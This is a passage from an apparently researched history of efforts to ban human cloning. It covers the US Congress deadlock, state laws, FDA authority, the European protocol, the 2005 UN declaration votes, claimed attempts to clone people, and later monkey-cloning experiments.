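President George W. Bush indicated that he would sign the House bill, but the Senate never voted on it. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, had introduced a matching total ban in the Senate, and Feinstein and Kennedy again offered a partial one. By late March 2002 each bill seemed to be a few votes short of a majority. In June, Brownback and his Democratic co-sponsor, Mary Landrieu, tested support for a moratorium instead of a permanent ban, while two supporters of research cloning, Arlen Specter and Tom Harkin, considered adding stricter controls on laboratories. Neither compromise won over enough senators.

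In December 2002 Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned baby. It gave no proof, but several members of Congress responded with new bills. The House passed the total ban again on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155, according to *Cloning*, an NIH page on pending legislation. The Senate again took no action.

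Members of Congress reintroduced both kinds of bill in 2005. In 2007 the House, then controlled by Democrats, rejected a partial ban by 204 to 213. Total bans introduced in 2009 and 2013 never reached a vote. In May 2013, the same month the second of these was introduced, scientists in Oregon announced that they had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Bond's opponents could now have cited an actual experiment, and his supporters could have cited an actual supply of cloned embryos. But The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a report that argues for a total ban, found that policymakers had said almost nothing about the experiment.

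### Why both sides preferred no law

The deadlock follows from the way each side ranked the three possible outcomes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of research cloning | Total ban | No law | Partial ban |
| Supporters of research cloning | Partial ban | No law | Total ban |

Both sides of the debate over research cloning want to forbid reproductive cloning, but each prefers no law to the other's bill. If a senator proposes a total ban, supporters of research cloning block it. If a senator proposes a partial ban, which forbids only reproductive cloning, opponents of research cloning block it. Each side needs only 41 senators to do this, so Congress passes no law, even though that is neither side's first choice.

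The result depends on the voting rules and on both sides preferring no law to the other's bill. Where a simple majority can pass a bill, the larger side gets its first choice, as opponents of research cloning did in the House in 2001 and 2003. If either side had considered having no law the worst outcome, it would have accepted the other's bill.

Supporters of research cloning ranked a total ban last because it would have ended that research. Weldon's bill would also have banned imports of products made from cloned embryos, and critics said this would have kept Americans from receiving treatments developed abroad.

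People who opposed all cloning refused to ban reproductive cloning alone, even though they could have. Their main argument was that a partial ban lets a laboratory create an embryo and then makes it a crime to place the embryo in a womb, the only place where it could survive to birth. The laboratory can then only destroy the embryo or keep it frozen. To people who regard the embryo as a human being, such a law requires killing. Opponents called these bills "clone-and-kill". Joel Brind, a biology professor whose letter Bond read into the Congressional Record, described a partial ban as "worse than no legislation at all".

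A partial ban does not strictly require anyone to destroy an embryo, because freezing is legal. Opponents of a partial ban also seem to have blamed it for the deaths of embryos that laboratories could already create and destroy without it. But they cared about what the state approved as well as how many embryos died, and they thought a statute permitting the research would make it harder to stop later.

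Opponents of banning only implantation also had a practical objection. The President's Council on Bioethics set out the argument that such a ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Companies could keep embryo production secret, and medical confidentiality would hide the transfer to a womb. If officials discovered a cloned pregnancy, they could prevent the birth only by forcing an abortion, which the Council called untenable.

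In 2001 Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, proposed a bill that tried to avoid the main objection, which was that a ban would order embryos destroyed. It would have outlawed cloning done with the intention of implanting the embryo. The crime would take place when the scientist made the embryo, and the law would not say what should happen to embryos made for research. Congress did not adopt this wording either. It might have answered the objection, but it would still have left research cloning legal.

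The deadlock hurt supporters of research cloning less than its opponents. Without a law, research cloning stayed legal as long as scientists used private money, so supporters already had most of what they wanted. The biotechnology industry and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, thought new legislation was unnecessary because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already regulate cloning. In 1998, Feinstein, Durbin and others had cited the agency's claim to this authority as a reason not to hurry.

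Not all legislators fit the table. Members cast 427 votes on Greenwood's amendment and the same number on Weldon's bill. If the same people voted both times, at least 16 of the 178 who wanted to allow research cloning also voted for the total ban, since only 162 voted against it. These members apparently preferred either ban to no law. The Senate had too few people like them to give either bill sixty votes.

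CGS attributes the failure to the country's division over abortion and the strength of its biotechnology lobby. The United States also had no law on what scientists could do with embryos, so every cloning bill became a vote on embryo research. Britain and Germany had passed such laws in 1990, and their later debates about cloning could build on them. For campaigners who cite cloning as a precedent, the American failure is a warning about the scope of a ban. Americans agreed that nobody should make a cloned child, but Congress could not find a way to forbid it without also deciding whether to allow embryo research, which divided the country.

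### The President's Council and its seven options

The President's Council on Bioethics looked for a way out in 2002. It considered seven policies, and its members supported only two of them.

| Option | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-regulation | No new law | No new law | 0 |
| 2. Ban plus silence | Banned | No new law | 0 |
| 3. Ban plus regulation | Banned | Allowed under regulation | 7 |
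| 4. Regulation of both | Regulated | Regulated | 0 |
| 5. Ban on both | Banned | Banned | 0 |
| 6. Ban plus moratorium | Banned | Banned for four years | 10 |
| 7. Moratorium on both | Banned for a time | Banned for a time | 0 |

Nobody on the Council recommended option 5, the policy that the House had passed a year earlier. Some of the ten members who chose option 6 believed that research cloning could never be ethical and wanted time to persuade the country. Others wanted time to write regulations, and argued that without a moratorium scientists would have little reason to help design them, because they could carry on with their research.

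The majority for a moratorium formed late. The Congressional Research Service reports that at a meeting on 20 June 2002, nine members supported regulated research cloning with no moratorium, and eight did not. (The eighteenth member had attended no meetings and did not vote.) Two of the nine then switched to the moratorium because they thought the country needed more time to discuss the research, though they had no ethical objection to it. The vote was therefore ten to seven for a moratorium, even though a majority of the voting members thought research cloning morally acceptable.

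A moratorium added a fourth outcome to the ranking, one that people on both sides could prefer to no law. It succeeded in a council of seventeen voters, two of whom were willing to change their positions. Critics objected that even a temporary ban would delay promising medical research and drive scientists abroad. Brownback and Landrieu had already failed to find enough support for a moratorium in the Senate.

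### What exists instead of a federal ban

The FDA, which regulates medicines, asserted its authority over cloning in 1998. It wrote that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. In March 2001 it wrote to researchers again, saying that they would need the same clearance as for testing a new drug on people.

The FDA's claim to authority over human cloning is legally weak. Some legal scholars see little evidence that a cloned embryo is a "drug". In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics noted that nobody had tested the claim, and that the FDA had never tried to regulate the use of embryos from ordinary IVF. The agency is also limited to considering safety and effectiveness, so it could not refuse to allow cloning on moral grounds if cloning became safe. Even so, the FDA acted on its claim in April 2001, when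 it investigated a Clonaid laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, which closed soon afterwards.

The Dickey Amendment restricts how public money is spent. Congress must renew it with each health budget, and did so every year from 1997 to 2006. Its definition of an embryo includes one made by cloning, so NIH cannot pay a scientist to make cloned human embryos. The 2009 NIH rules also deny funding for research on stem cells from cloned embryos, even if private money paid for the cloning. From 2004, another budget rider stopped the patent office from granting patents on human organisms. None of these measures prevents a private clinic from trying to produce a cloned child.

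The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* counted seven states with total bans and ten with partial bans in 2015. More than half of the states had no law on cloning. The split fits the explanation for the deadlock in Congress, because a side with a secure majority in a state can pass its first choice. Iowa replaced its total ban with a partial one in 2007.

In 1997, the year Dolly the sheep made the news, California made it illegal to create a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy. The law was due to expire on 1 January 2003, and in 2002 the legislature replaced it with a version that also covered embryos made with animal eggs. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 71, which added a right to conduct research cloning to the state constitution and created an agency to fund stem cell research, with $3 billion committed over ten years. California therefore bans reproductive cloning but funds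 research cloning, which begins with the same steps.

California renewed its law before it expired, but Louisiana's 1999 ban lapsed in 2003 and had still not been replaced in 2015. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had hoped that expiry dates would prompt reviews, but they also meant that a state could lose its ban simply because legislators did not act.

State laws also give opponents of cloning some protection if the courts reject a federal ban. Some legal scholars think such a ban would violate a constitutional right to make decisions about reproduction, while others doubt the right extends to cloning. Congress has never passed a ban that would let the Supreme Court settle the question.

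As of 2026, the United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. A doctor who tried it with private money in a state without its own ban would break no cloning statute, but would be defying the FDA and might be sued if the mother or child were harmed. In 2015 the states without a ban included Florida, Pennsylvania and Oregon. Scientists in Oregon had made cloned human embryos in 2013 and derived stem cells from them.

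## From a treaty proposal to a divided declaration: international texts on cloning, 1997 to 2005

A national ban applies in only one country, and a doctor can avoid it by moving to another. Governments therefore looked for international rules. By 2005 they had one binding treaty, which about half of Europe's states have joined, and two declarations with no legal force. They had also discussed a worldwide treaty for more than three years but failed to agree on one because of research cloning, as Congress had.

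### The UNESCO declaration and the European protocol

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, acted first. Its General Conference adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights on 11 November 1997, less than nine months after the news about Dolly. Article 11 rules out "practices which are contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning of human beings". It also invites states to work together to identify such practices and act against them, but does not mention research cloning.

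The Conference adopted the declaration unanimously, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 1998. But UNESCO describes the states' commitment as a moral one. Governments could agree to it without changing any law, and the only kind of cloning it named was reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone defended.

Europe gained a treaty on cloning two months later, on 12 January 1998, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, added a protocol to its convention on biomedicine, which had opened for signature in April 1997. Article 1 of the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) forbids "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", whether that other person is living or dead. Two people count as genetically identical if they share the same genes in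 the nucleus, so the ban clearly covers the method used to create Dolly, whereas it is arguable whether the German and Israeli definitions do. A state that joins cannot make exceptions on grounds such as public health, but it can leave the protocol at three to four months' notice.

The drafters deliberately left "human being" undefined, which allowed states that disagreed about embryos to sign the same text. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998), each country defines the term in its own law. The protocol forbids creating any cloned embryo in countries whose law treats embryos as human beings, but elsewhere it forbids only attempts to produce a cloned child. The Netherlands declared when it signed that it took the term to mean someone who has been born.

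This flexibility was limited because a state can ratify the protocol only if it also ratifies the convention, and Article 18 of the convention forbids creating human embryos for research. A government that licensed research cloning would therefore have trouble ratifying the convention, even if it could accept the protocol.

The protocol needed five ratifications to take effect, and it came into force on 1 March 2001 after Slovakia, Slovenia, Greece, Spain and Georgia ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (2026) list the same 24 parties. Nine more states, including France, Italy and Sweden, have signed without ratifying. Thirteen of the Council's 46 members have not signed, including Germany, Britain, Belgium, Austria and Ireland. The United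 States, Canada, Japan and Australia, which were also eligible, have not signed either.

Britain gave a procedural reason for staying out. In January 1998 the journalist Jeremy Laurance reported in *The Independent* that Britain had not signed the protocol because it had not signed the convention, which other governments had agreed during a British election campaign. In 1999 ministers told the UK Parliament that they fully supported the protocol's principles but were still consulting on the convention. Britain has never signed either. The better explanation is probably that the convention bans creating embryos for research, which British law has allowed under licence since 1990.

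Germany and France both punish cloning under national law but are not parties to the protocol, so the list of parties is a poor guide to which countries ban it. As a precedent, the protocol shows that governments can write a binding international ban on something that nobody has done. But it does not bind Britain, the United States, China or South Korea, where much of the work on cloned human embryos has taken place.

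### France and Germany propose a narrow treaty

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to prepare a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning only. *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, by the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), explains that although both countries already prohibited research cloning at home, they left it out of the proposal because they thought a treaty covering both kinds could never win general agreement. They thought governments could settle the easier matter first, then use that treaty as a model for harder questions in human genetics.

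The General Assembly took up the idea on 12 December 2001 and set up a committee open to all member states. According to the United Nations' chronology of the talks, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the committee had to agree on a mandate defining what the treaty would cover before negotiations could start. It began on 25 February 2002 with a day of briefings from five experts in genetics and bioethics. Delegates met again that September and in the autumns of 2003 and 2004, but they never agreed on the mandate, so treaty negotiations never began.

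Supporters of the plan had hoped the United States would object without trying to stop it, but by early 2002 American diplomats were lobbying other delegations against it. By the autumn, about forty countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too. That was enough to hold up the plan, because the General Assembly's legal committee, which handled the subject, normally works by consensus. The Assembly postponed the matter for a year.

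Mahnoush Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, lists ten states that sponsored the 2001 resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Portugal, Nigeria and Honduras (*Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2006). Critics of the narrow treaty objected, like opponents of a partial ban in Congress, that it would seem to permit the creation and destruction of cloned embryos.

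Germany came to doubt its own proposal because the treaty seemed to tolerate research cloning. Members of several parties disliked seeing their government promote it, and early in 2003 the Bundestag voted to instruct the government to change its position at the UN.

### Two rival drafts and a postponement by one vote

In April 2003 Costa Rica sent the UN a complete draft treaty against all human cloning. By the autumn, 45 states, including the United States, Italy and Spain, were sponsoring a resolution in favour of a total ban. Fourteen states, including Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, sponsored a rival resolution for a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. France and Germany sponsored neither resolution.

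Some delegates suggested borrowing the European solution, in which the treaty would ban the cloning of a "human being" and each country would define the term. Arsanjani reports that supporters of a total ban refused. They wanted the treaty to protect embryos everywhere, and under this wording a country could define "human being" to exclude them.

On 6 November 2003 the legal committee, in which every member state has a seat, was considering both resolutions. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of mostly Muslim states, moved to postpone the debate until 2005. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. France, Germany, Britain, China, India, Japan and Russia voted for it. The United States, Italy, Spain, Australia and Norway voted against.

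If one of the 80 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed, and the committee could have voted on the resolutions. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, supporters of a total ban knew they had enough votes to win. The UN would then have begun to negotiate a treaty that several countries with advanced research had no intention of joining. France and Germany opposed research cloning but voted to postpone because, according to the Center, they expected a bitter negotiation in which delegates would mostly fight about its purpose.

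The postponement was shorter than the one the committee had voted for. When the full General Assembly considered the matter on 9 December, Costa Rica made a new proposal. The Assembly did not act on that proposal or on the committee's recommendation, but decided without a vote to return to cloning in 2004.

### The debate of October 2004

Both sides returned with more sponsors, over sixty for the Costa Rican resolution and over twenty for the Belgian one. The United Nations' *Some Delegates Favour Convention Imposing Total Ban* (2004) summarises the debate on 21 October.

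Roberto Tovar, Costa Rica's foreign minister, said his country could not accept the creation of embryos for experiments that destroy them. He argued that adult stem cells could cure the same diseases, and that if governments allowed research cloning, unscrupulous scientists could attempt reproductive cloning. His resolution asked states to forbid research on human cloning until the treaty was ready, but it would not have stopped scientists from cloning DNA, tissues, plants or animals. Portugal's delegate feared that millions of women in developing countries would be offered money for their eggs. The British delegate disputed this in the same debate, saying that Britain had a national stem cell bank and that a fairly small number of cell lines would eventually match all the main tissue types.

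The treaty proposed in the Belgian resolution would have banned reproductive cloning without exception and also required every state to ban, suspend or strictly regulate research cloning. Marc Pecsteen, who introduced the resolution for Belgium, argued that a treaty banning all cloning would fail to attract the countries with the scientific capacity to clone, whose participation mattered most. Britain's delegate confirmed this the same morning, saying that Britain would neither help negotiate such a treaty nor sign it.

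China had objected to any rules on research cloning in the treaty but now offered to accept some, which its delegate called an important concession. Singapore's delegate complained that a group of states had taken an "all-or-nothing attitude" and that three years had passed without results.

The Islamic states asked both sides not to force a vote. Arsanjani considers this a safe strategy, because some of them had close relations with powerful countries on each side. The UN was also negotiating a treaty on nuclear terrorism, and some Islamic states had reason to insist that it adopt important treaties by consensus. Several also wanted to learn more about stem cells before taking a position. Supporters of a partial ban encouraged this because they expected that delegates who heard more from scientists would be less inclined to forbid the research. Supporters of a total ban were unenthusiastic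 about further briefings for the same reason.

### Italy, Honduras and the votes of 2005

By 19 November 2004 another divisive vote was approaching, and Italy proposed that the committee write a declaration instead of a treaty. The Scientist's *UN proposes cloning compromise* reported that the idea came out of last-minute talks between the two sides. Some states had suggested agreeing on a declaration first and a treaty later. Arsanjani notes that some supporters of a partial ban thought Italy had acted too early, because the two sides had not finished negotiating the wording. The committee agreed to return to the question in February 2005, when a working group would have three days to complete the text.

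The working group did not reach agreement either. News reports credit Honduras with the text the committee voted on. The Catholic News Agency (2005) reports that Honduras introduced it on the last day, and India Environment Portal's *UN wants human cloning banned* (2005) adds that the Bush administration backed it. However, the United Nations (2005) catalogues the document as the "Chairman's text", dated 16 February. Honduras most likely asked for a vote on compromise wording the chairman had circulated.

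The committee met on 18 February, and Belgium proposed three amendments. The table gives the results from the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), along with the earlier vote to postpone and the final General Assembly vote.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the debate until 2005 | 80 | 79 | 15 | Passed |
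| 18 February 2005 | Vote on the new text before Italy's | 69 | 39 | 39 | Passed |
| 18 February 2005 | Belgium: cite UNESCO's Article 11 in the preamble | 59 | 47 | 41 | Passed |
| 18 February 2005 | Belgium: delete the paragraph on protecting human life | 48 | 57 | 42 | Failed |
| 18 February 2005 | Belgium: ban reproductive cloning by name, and other cloning only where it conflicts with human dignity | 52 | 55 | 42 | Failed |
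| 18 February 2005 | Recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 | Passed |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly: adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 | Passed |

Because of the amendment on Article 11, the declaration condemns reproductive cloning by name, but only in the preamble. Even this was opposed by 47 states, including the United States and Costa Rica, which had wanted reproductive cloning banned from the start. They presumably thought that singling it out would imply that research cloning was less serious.

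Belgium's last amendment, which would have put an explicit call to ban reproductive cloning into the main part of the text, came closest to saving the original plan. It failed by three votes. Forty-two countries, including Germany, abstained, and it would have passed if four of them had voted for it.

The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March with 84 votes in favour, from 44 per cent of the UN's 191 members. Seven more delegations, including Russia's and Nigeria's, later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour. Their votes would have brought the total to 91, still less than half of the membership.

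### The ambiguous wording

The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the ...". It also calls on them to protect human life adequately in the life sciences, to forbid genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, and to prevent the exploitation of women. Under the declaration, states should pass the necessary laws without delay and take diseases such as AIDS and malaria into account when they fund medical research.

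In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because" or "to the extent that". If it means "because", the declaration condemns all human cloning. If it means "to the extent that", states should ban only the forms that conflict with human dignity and human life, and each government can decide which those are. The French and Spanish versions, which Arsanjani quotes, use phrases that ordinarily mean "to the extent that". Belgium's failed amendment also contained "inasmuch as". Its sponsors accepted that phrase, but they wanted a separate, unconditional call to ban reproductive cloning and no reference to human life.

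The term "human life" was also ambiguous. A government that believes human life begins when an egg starts to divide will conclude that the declaration rules out research cloning, while one that believes it begins later can conclude that it does not. Delegates knew this when they voted. South Korea's delegate said that each state should interpret the term for itself, and voted against the declaration. Russia's delegate voted for it in the committee but hoped that states would leave room for research cloning. Britain's delegate acknowledged that some states had voted for the text because it was ambiguous, but said that Britain could not in good faith support words that others could interpret as a call for a total ban.

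### How states explained their votes

Almost every delegate who opposed the declaration also condemned reproductive cloning. The British delegate called reproductive cloning an abhorrent prospect and urged all states to ban it, but said that the declaration did not bind Britain and that research cloning would continue there. The Belgian delegate said that the controversial process and divided vote had made the text less valid, and that his country did not feel bound by it. The Chinese delegate objected that the language was vague and could be read as a ban on research cloning, and said that China would continue to oppose reproductive cloning and strictly control research cloning.

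Singapore's delegate was angrier. He said that everyone agreed reproductive cloning should be banned, but that states wanting to stop useful medical research had "hijacked" that concern.

Turkey's delegate explained that the members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference had abstained because they regretted that the committee had held a vote. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reported that all Islamic nations abstained, but the roll call shows that Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Bangladesh, Qatar, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour.

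Canada, France and Norway voted against the declaration even though they banned all human cloning at home, including for research. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. Canada's delegate feared that the vote had entrenched the disagreement, and objected that the text had strayed into reproductive rights. France's delegate said that there was clear agreement on banning reproductive cloning, but that her country could not support statements that might be read as a ban on research cloning. Germany also banned all human cloning and voted in favour, but its delegate said that this was "not a day to celebrate".

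### A norm, or a missed agreement

Supporters thought the declaration had established a principle. The American delegate said the international community had confirmed its abhorrence of cloning. Austin Ruse, president of C-FAM, a Catholic lobby group that had taken part in the process, told the Catholic News Agency that the declaration was "a powerful message to the world". He expected it to encourage national legislatures, including the US Senate, to pass similar bans.

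There is little sign of that effect. The Senate never passed a ban. Britain and Japan said on the day of the committee vote that their policies would not change. Australia voted for the declaration in March 2005 and legalised research cloning in December 2006. States had already agreed more firmly on a principle about reproductive cloning when they unanimously adopted UNESCO's Article 11. The 2005 declaration added a disputed principle about research cloning and weakened the appearance of agreement on the rest. Finland's delegate regretted that the committee had failed to send the world a strong and unanimous message.

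The other interpretation is that governments could have reached an agreement on reproductive cloning but failed to. The Center for Genetics and Society leans toward this view, as did the delegates of Singapore and France. They had good evidence, since nobody in the debates defended reproductive cloning and the Belgian resolution allowed any country to ban research cloning at home. The resolution also required countries that permitted the research to control it, a requirement China had at first resisted.

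But states that all condemn an act may not all be willing to sign a treaty against it. In 2004, more than sixty states sponsored the resolution for a total ban. Many of the sponsors had a serious objection to a narrower treaty against reproductive cloning alone, which would have tacitly approved research cloning. Supporters of the narrow treaty also never showed that they had a majority. Their last chance, the amendment of February 2005, lost by 52 votes to 55. It therefore seems too strong to call agreement on the narrow treaty "available", although it was closer than any alternative.

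The two groups at the UN blocked each other differently from the senators in Washington. A simple majority of the committee could have sent a total ban to negotiation in 2003, but Britain and China could have made the treaty nearly useless by staying out. Supporters of a narrow treaty could have gone ahead without the United States and Costa Rica, perhaps outside the UN, as European governments had done in 1998. They seem to have judged that a treaty without general support was not worth having. Belgium's delegate argued in 2004 that states should not base international law on a vote that divided them.

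The failure to agree a narrow treaty probably mattered most in countries with no cloning law, where a treaty would have given governments a text to copy and a reason to act. Britain and Japan already had their own bans, and several other supporters had one or were preparing one. The United States had none, but ratification would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which had failed to pass either kind of cloning bill. The episode is discouraging in one respect for international bans on other technologies. Delegates condemned the same act for more than three years but never began to draft a treaty against it, because many would accept one only if it also settled a related question.

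### Attempts to reopen the treaty

The most prominent attempt to revive the treaty came from the United Nations University, a research body within the UN system. In November 2007 its Institute of Advanced Studies published *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable: Future Options for UN Governance*, which Live Science summarised in *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. The report considered several options and concluded that a binding worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, with each country free to permit strictly controlled research cloning, had the best political prospects. This was close to Belgium's 2004 proposal.

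Brendan Tobin, a co-author of the report, said that more than fifty countries had passed bans by then. He thought national laws were not enough, because without an international prohibition the International Court of Justice might find reproductive cloning legal in some countries. Without a ban, he said, it was "just a matter of time until cloned individuals share the planet". If governments could not compromise, the report recommended that they prepare by guaranteeing clones full human rights and protecting them from abuse and discrimination. No confirmed human clone has appeared in the nineteen years since, so nobody has had to apply that advice.

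In the same month, scientists announced that they had reprogrammed human cells, which gave laboratories a way to make tissue matching a patient without creating an embryo. This might have made research cloning easier to give up, but it did not lead governments to resume negotiations. In 2008 UNESCO's bioethics committee set up a working group to examine whether the world needed a binding convention against reproductive cloning. Member states resisted the idea for several years and became more receptive in 2015, but no treaty has followed.

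## Why no cloned child is known to have been born, 1998 to 2026

Without a treaty, anyone who wanted to clone a person could look for a country that had not banned it. Several people said they would clone someone, and one company said it had, but none of them produced a child whose DNA confirmed the claim. A cloned child would look like any other, so a secret birth is possible, but no evidence of one has appeared in nearly three decades.

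For much of this period nobody knew how to clone a human being, and the scientists who have since come closest have shown no wish to try. The bans may therefore not be the reason no cloned child is known to have been born.

### The people who said they would

Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, first announced his plan to clone humans at a symposium on reproductive technology, a month before it alarmed Congress in January 1998, according to the BioWorld reporter Seachrist. In *Excerpts from Palca's Report*, an NPR transcript, he describes a profitable "human clone clinic" in greater Chicago. He gave himself 18 months. But he had no money and no firm commitment from a doctor to perform the procedure, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The acting head of the FDA said the agency would take legal action against anyone who tried to clone a human without applying for permission, according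 to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Warns Against Human Cloning Attempt*. Seed seems never to have done anything that would have prompted such action.

Severino Antinori, the Italian doctor whom British peers worried about in 2001, and his partner Panayiotis Zavos both worked in fertility medicine. In August 2001 they told a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington that they had recruited hundreds of couples and would begin cloning in Europe that November, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning*. Both men later said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

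In April 2009 Zavos made the more detailed claim that he had made 14 cloned human embryos and transferred 11 of them to four women, none of whom became pregnant (Connor 2009, *Fertility expert*). He had clinics in Kentucky and Cyprus but did this work in a secret laboratory, probably in a part of the Middle East where cloning was not banned. Peter Williams, a documentary maker who filmed the attempts from 2003, said he was there when Zavos's colleague Karl Illmensee did the cloning.

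Other specialists were scornful. Lord Winston, a leading British fertility doctor, said he knew of no credible evidence that Zavos could clone anyone (Connor, 2009, *Scientists and ethicists unite to attack doctor's clone plan*). Even if Zavos told the truth, the embryos probably had little chance of becoming a child. Some had only four cells when he transferred them, the most advanced had 32, and cloned human embryos in those years usually stopped growing after a few divisions.

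The clearest case of a regulator stepping in involved Clonaid, a company that the Raëlian religious movement founded about three months after the news of Dolly. It planned to charge $200,000 per clone, according to WWRN's *Cloned in the USA*, and a bereaved father named Hunt put $500,000 into its secret laboratory in West Virginia. After the FDA inspected the laboratory in 2001, its director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, agreed not to attempt cloning until its legality was settled, according to a notice from Hamilton College (2001), where she had once taught. But the presenter of CNN's *Raelian Researchers Hope to Clone Humans* (2001) introduced her as saying that the work would continue in another country.

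Clonaid moved to the Bahamas and, in December 2002, announced the birth of a cloned baby. It promised a DNA test, then said the parents had refused. Michael Guillen, the journalist who had offered to arrange the testing, gave up in January 2003 and said he could not rule out "an elaborate hoax", according to PBS NewsHour's *Clonaid's Deadline Passes With No Proof of Human Clone* (2003). Robert Lanza, a scientist at a rival company that cloned embryos for research, asked why Clonaid had not bought a home DNA kit. By 2004 Clonaid claimed 14 cloned children, but few people believed it. The FDA had stopped one project in the United States, but that project would almost certainly have failed anyway.

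### What laboratories could do, and when

When these people made their announcements, even the best laboratories could not keep a cloned human embryo alive for the five or six days needed to obtain stem cells. In March 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported in the journal *Science* that he had done so. The next year he reported 11 stem cell lines from 185 eggs. His work seemed to make cloned babies possible as well, but by December 2005 it had turned out to be fraudulent.

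The genuine breakthrough came from Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon, which had used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone monkey embryos. In 2007 the team obtained stem cells from some of the embryos, but it could not produce a baby monkey. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports that the team transferred one series of 67 embryos to ten females. Five pregnancies began, but only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and that pregnancy ended in miscarriage after 81 days, about halfway to term.

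In 2013 Mitalipov's team cloned human embryos, partly by adding caffeine to the liquid they grew in. About one in five reached the blastocyst stage, when a doctor could plausibly transfer them to a womb. Other laboratories quickly repeated the work, and in 2014 scientists did the same with cells from adults. One team that year expected only about 10 per cent of eggs to become blastocysts, compared with about half of fertilised eggs in ordinary IVF.

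Technical failure is enough to explain why there were no cloned children until 2013. Parliaments had passed most of their bans by then. Without the bans, there would probably still have been no cloned children in those years, unless open competition had produced the breakthrough sooner.

After 2013, monkey experiments are the best guide to what would happen if a woman carried a cloned embryo. In January 2018, a team in Shanghai led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, and it has since published two larger series.

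| Year reported | Monkey | Cloned embryos transferred | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (Oregon) | Rhesus | 67 | 0 |
| 2018 (Shanghai) | Crab-eating macaque | About 80 | 2 |
| 2019 (Shanghai) | Crab-eating macaque, gene-edited | 325 | 5 |
| 2024 (Shanghai) | Rhesus, standard method | 484 | 1, which died within a day |
| 2024 (Shanghai) | Rhesus, with a replacement placenta | 11 | 1, healthy after two years |

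The 2018 success came from six pregnancies. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports using 65 surrogate mothers, or 13 for each live birth. The method did not carry over easily even to rhesus monkeys, a closely related species. The Shanghai team used 96 surrogates in that attempt, and no infant survived.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, investigated why cloned rhesus monkeys often die before birth. Most of the cloned fetuses died at around day 40 of pregnancy, while losses among fetuses conceived by fertilisation were most common about a hundred days later. A cell controls its genes partly through small chemical tags on its DNA, and in some genes these tags normally keep either the mother's or the father's copy switched off. The cloned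 embryos had fewer tags overall than fertilised ones, and in several of these genes the normal difference between the two copies had disappeared. The clones' placentas were overgrown and contained calcium deposits.

The team therefore gave the clone another embryo's placenta. At the blastocyst stage, an embryo has an outer shell, which becomes the placenta, and an inner clump of cells, which becomes the fetus. The scientists replaced the inner clump of a fertilised embryo with one from a cloned embryo. They transferred 11 of these combined embryos to seven surrogates. Two became pregnant, and one gave birth to a healthy male. A single birth may have been luck, but it suggests that much of the danger in cloning primates lies in the placenta and that scientists may be able to reduce it.

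By then researchers had lost much of their reason to clone human embryos, because reprogrammed skin cells could supply patient-matched tissue instead. Cloning a child also starts with making a healthy cloned blastocyst, a skill many people would have learned through research into patient-matched tissue. Far fewer laboratories now have a reason to practise it. The longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but he meant that he had a supply of his own reprogrammed stem cells (Landymore, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, 2026).

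### Greely's puzzle

In the first years after Dolly, several people promised to clone a human being, though nobody could yet clone a monkey. The promises stopped once scientists could make cloned human embryos and, later, live monkeys. Greely called this "a real mystery" in February 2020. He knew of no attempt to clone a child, so he evidently did not accept Zavos's account. He was even more surprised that nobody had announced a plan to try since 2013.

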